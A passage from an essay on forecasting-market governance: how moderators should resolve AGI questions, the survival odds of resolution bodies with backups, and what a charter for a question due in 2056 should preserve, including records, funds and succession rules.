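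The moderator also disclosed large bets on "no". The remote-worker definition seemed harder to satisfy, which would have favoured those bets, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test, partly to avoid being accused of bias. Disclosing the bets was honest, but leaning against them was a poor way to choose a definition, because traders needed the one closest to the original meaning, whichever side it favoured. In the comments under *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader sensibly asked for moderators without positions.

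By November 2025 the moderator thought traders all agreed that an AGI would at least have to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, but one trader had called it "a pretty useless test" because many people would fail it too. An outsider summarising the discussion might have made the same mistake, but would not have had a bet that could make traders suspicious.

The choice hardly mattered for the 2026 deadline, because traders put the chance of a yes at only 1.1 percent that November. It matters much more for the market on AGI before 2027, now that OpenAI's president talks about an AGI era. Including a paragraph on the question's purpose and the name of a willing substitute would have prevented most of the trouble.

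### The chance that anyone is left

An institution with a chance p of lapsing each year survives n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent a year, its chance of lasting 30 years is about 55 percent. With an independent backup that has the same risk, the chance that at least one of them lasts 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.545)², or about 79 percent.

The last column of the table assumes that whenever one of the two lapses, the other finds a replacement before the next year begins, so the arrangement fails only if both lapse in the same year.

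| Yearly chance of lapsing | One body lasts 30 years | It or a fixed backup lasts | With lapsed bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 21% | 38% | 93% |

Replacing lapsed bodies helps far more than naming a single backup in 2026 and never revisiting the choice. But the table's figures hold only if the two bodies fail independently. Suppose half of each body's 2 percent risk comes from something they share, such as a donor. The chance that at least one lasts then falls from 79 to 69 percent, and replacing lapsed bodies raises it only to 74 percent. The backup should therefore have different funders and preferably be in a different country.

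Nobody knows the right rate for a forecasting organisation. For a small project, 5 percent is probably more realistic than 2 percent, because the AI Forecasting Resolution Council seems to have stopped early and the Loebner Prize has lapsed. The rate for a large university might be below 2 percent.

### What the charter should pass on

For a single question due in 2056, it is probably best to have a custodian keep the files and to form the panel about a year before the verdict. The custodian and a backup custodian could each list qualified people and draw the members from those lists by lot, as long as at least one member had worked on earlier rulings.

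1. A record of past rulings, with the reasons, the dissents and the version of the criteria that applied. The custodian can add to it by asking a temporary panel to judge a borderline system every five years. Successors may depart from an old reading if they explain why, but earlier scores should stand. The element unions have a similar rule, under which an element keeps its name even if someone successfully challenges who discovered it.
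2. The purpose of each question, which its author should write down before anyone makes a forecast.
3. Funds in a separate account. Five panelists at $5,000 each, the fee in the Rootclaim debate, would cost $25,000 today. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year and investments earn 5 percent, about $12,000 set aside now would pay them in 30 years. Spending $10,000 a year in today's money on a custodian until then would take about $211,000, so the waiting costs far more than the judging. Jaffe wanted the Clay prize money kept apart so that it would grow with inflation, but the institute's lawyer advised leaving that decision for later, and the institute did not separate it.
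4. A named backup that has agreed in writing and holds a full copy of the files. It should take over automatically if the custodian fails to publish a yearly confirmation that it is still active, and then name a new backup within a year.
5. A rule for ending the panel. It could close once it has given its verdict and the time for appeals has passed, or on a fixed final date if it can't decide, after publishing its members' probabilities. The rule should also specify who gets the remaining money and files. Jaffe's first outline of the prize, from 1998, would have transferred the fund to another body on the same conditions if the foundation ceased to exist.
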